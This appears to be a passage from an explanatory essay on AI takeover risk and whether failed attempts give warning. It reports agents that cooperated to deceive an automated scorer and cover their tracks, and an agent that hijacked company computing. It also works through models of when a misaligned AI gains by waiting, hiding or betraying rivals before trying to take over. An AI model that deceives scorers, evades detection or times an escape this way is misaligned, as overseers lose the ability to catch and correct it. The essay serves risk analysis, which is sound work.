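Her argument starts from how fast the behaviour changed. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent editing a test or opening a file of answers. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together for days on ways to deceive the scorer and cover their tracks. She thinks another jump of that size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. She also thinks they would probably be capable of this within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

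She thinks this could then lead to a takeover. The hidden copies could recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the company's security. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the copies could gain control of its operations and the development of later systems. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on those later systems. The July agents made little effort to hide from people because they were focused on the automatic scorer, but future agents might hide much better. Companies might also cover up the problem.

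In terms of the formula, Cotra expects p to rise while d, the share of failures noticed, falls. If d fell from one in five to one in 50, the example's total probability over endless attempts would rise from 39% to 99%.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares part of her concern. He wrote in September that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

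Cotra's forecast rests on judgement. She says the July incident *felt* more than halfway from those earlier cases of cheating to a full takeover, but there is no agreed scale for measuring this. The agents were pursuing good scores, and it isn't obvious that pursuing them more strongly would lead agents to try to run a company. People have also kept finding incidents since July, including the email scripts that an agent wrote but never ran. But none of these was as large as the July attack, and companies found some of the worst only by going back through old records. These incidents support her worry about slow detection better than her prediction that clear warnings will stop.

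### When a system that can plan would try

So far, we have assumed that the AI does not control p or n. But a misaligned system that can plan may choose when to make its attempt. If it waits, its chance of success may grow, and people will see fewer attempts in the meantime.

Suppose the system cares only about whether it eventually succeeds, and can try once. Let p(t) be its chance of success if it tries in month t. Let h be the monthly rate at which it loses the opportunity, because its developer replaces it, people catch it, or another AI gets there first. The chance that it still has the opportunity in month t is e^(−ht), so its overall chance of success is

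V(t) = p(t) × e^(−ht)

Waiting a little longer changes V at the rate

V′(t) = e^(−ht) × [p′(t) − h × p(t)]

where p′(t) is how fast p is rising. The first factor is always positive, so V rises as long as

p′(t)/p(t) > h

The system therefore gains by waiting while the growth rate of p exceeds the rate at which it risks losing its opportunity.

If p doubles every four months, its growth rate is ln(2)/4, or about 17% a month, which is higher than a risk of 10% a month but lower than one of 25%. If p starts at 1%, the overall chances are as follows.

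| Months before trying | Chance of success if it still can try | Overall chance at 10% risk a month | Overall chance at 25% risk a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 2% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 8% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 24 | 64% | 5.8% | 0.2% |

If the risk h is 25%, the system does best to try immediately, even though the attempt has a 99% chance of failing. Raising h above 17%, for example by replacing models more often, would therefore make an early attempt more attractive, though it would probably fail.

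Even a patient system would not wait until it was certain to win. Since p can't exceed 100%, its growth must eventually slow. If p follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts by doubling every four months, its growth rate is 17% × (1 − p) a month, and the system does best to try when p reaches 1 − h/17%. If the risk h is 10% a month, the system would try when its chance of success was about 42%, while it was still more likely to fail. If h is 1% a month, it would wait until its chance was about 94%.

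Waiting can leave people with fewer failed attempts to learn from and put them in more danger. If ten independent systems all tried immediately, the chance of at least one success would be 9.6%, and there would be nine or ten failures. If all ten planned to wait a year at a 10% monthly risk, the chance would be 22%, with about three failures on average.

Two of the assumptions could easily be wrong. The system has to act on its own estimate of p, so it will try too soon if it overestimates its abilities. And if the system is willing to leave the attempt to a successor with the same goal, h includes only the risk that people stop the whole line of models.

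### Whether there is only one try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish the time before AI becomes able to kill everyone if it tries from the time after. Developers can observe and correct their failures before that point, but they would not survive a serious failure after it. Researchers must therefore develop their methods on systems that have no realistic chance of taking over, and then rely on those methods for systems that do.

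A supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed in the comments on *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares testing an AI to testing whether a colleague named Bob would abuse power as a dictator. Someone could make Bob pretend dictator of a town, but the townspeople would be watching and could still overrule him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to create a similar temptation for an AI in a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this would depend on an untested theory of how its mind works.

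Their argument requires only that too little of each earlier lesson carries over. In the falling-p example, suppose people notice every failure, but only a fifth of each repair also works on systems that can take over. For those systems, p falls by 2% instead of 10% after each failure, so the result is 39%, the same as when people notice one failure in five.

Barak rejects the sharp division. He expects a long sequence of models, each a little more capable and with a little more responsibility than the last, so that researchers only have to extend their methods one step at a time. He thinks that with so many copies and companies, a tendency to pursue hidden goals would show up in progressively larger failures well before any could be fatal. He finds it implausible that a model would care only about taking over, identify with future models, and hide perfectly until one of them was ready, since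 current AI is not perfect at anything. He does not conclude that humanity is safe, but he thinks that if things go badly, it will be because people had many chances to get it right and failed each time.

One respondent argues that people could learn from every failure they see and still be testing their methods for the first time when they face a system that can win. Another imagines that AIs above some capability level can reliably wait without anyone noticing, but need to be far more capable to take over. Researchers could then study only the less capable schemers that get caught, and these may differ from the others in the ways that matter. A third expects observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests, and this would look like progress.

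The events of 2026 support Barak on one point. A respondent wrote that he did not expect an AI to scheme against its own company, take over its data centre and cause further mischief before people caught it. If he did expect this, he would think there were several chances to learn. The July agents did something partly similar. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. But the agents were seeking better scores and did not try to take over the company, so the incident is weaker evidence about systems that have a reason to wait.

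### Rivals and poor planners

The blogger titotal argues that a misaligned AI may be unable to wait because of other misaligned AIs. If one wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with pencils, at most one can succeed. Even an updated version of the same system is a rival if its goals have changed slightly.

In titotal's model, P is an AI's chance of defeating humanity, and N is the number of AIs that would then fight over the result. If they are all equally strong, each has an overall chance of P/N, so an AI should wait as long as P grows faster than N. This is the earlier waiting rule with the growth rate of N in place of h. If P doubles every four months and the number of rivals doubles every six, the AI should wait. If the number of rivals doubles every three months, its best chance is to attack immediately, even at odds of 1% or worse. Weak systems that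 improve slowly would therefore be the most willing to attack at poor odds, and titotal expects a slow takeover to come with a "fireworks display" of warning shots.

This depends on the AIs having incompatible goals and pursuing them above all else, which titotal assumes for the sake of argument. If they can cooperate, they can pool their knowledge and wait together, which titotal thinks is probably the worst outcome for people. To show why cooperation would break down, titotal gives an example in which two AIs that both wait have a 50% chance each, while one that betrays a waiting partner has a 51% chance. Even a slight risk that the betrayal would fail would cancel out such a small gain. If the gain were much larger, cooperation would be less stable.

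The agents in the July attack cooperated readily, but they had similar tasks and no reason to fight over the result. We still don't know how AIs with conflicting long-term goals would treat one another.

Early attempts might also come from systems that plan badly. The first AIs with any chance of causing a catastrophe will probably be weaker than later ones, and current language models have difficulty carrying out long plans and recovering when a plan goes wrong. Such a system might never work out that it should wait. Its attempts would have a low p, and people would have a good chance of noticing the failures.

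This is a reason to expect warnings, but they would come from an unrepresentative group of systems. Developers would catch and retrain the impatient systems, leaving any patient ones in place. Repairs would lower p for the patient systems only if they fixed weaknesses in training or security that had helped both kinds.

### Whether other AIs would stop one that defects

Other AIs could also help people stop an attempt. The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* models several AIs created to look after different people's interests. Each has some chance, averaging 5%, of turning against humanity, and the others can shut down a defector if their combined capability is greater than the defector's.

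If the AIs can't work together at all, only the most capable one can escape, so the chance of catastrophe is the chance that it defects. Adding more AIs doesn't lower that chance. If they cooperate perfectly and have similar capabilities, adding more makes catastrophe very unlikely.

The post mostly considers cases in between, where each extra AI contributes less. With a moderate penalty for working in a group, M equally capable AIs are √M times as strong as one, so nine are three times as strong. The post also supposes that escaping is probably easier than catching an escapee. At its central estimate, this advantage cuts the nine AIs' strength to 1.1 times the defector's, which is barely enough. For 199 AIs, the same calculation gives 5.2 times the defector's strength.

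The post uses a range of values for these factors and finds that with ten AIs of fairly similar capability, the chance of catastrophe is 15% or less with 95% confidence. With 200, it is at most 1%. But if the AIs keep improving at different rates, the best may become far more capable than the rest, and the chance of catastrophe is still quite likely to exceed 10% even with 200 AIs.

These results assume that each AI decides independently whether to defect and that defectors never secretly help each other. With 200 AIs and a 5% chance each, about ten would defect on average, leaving about 190 loyal ones to stop them. If all 200 were copies of one model, and the 5% was the chance that its training had made it disloyal, there would be a 5% chance that they all defected, with none left to resist. The risk would then be at least 5% rather than the calculated 1%, and adding more copies would not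 reduce it.
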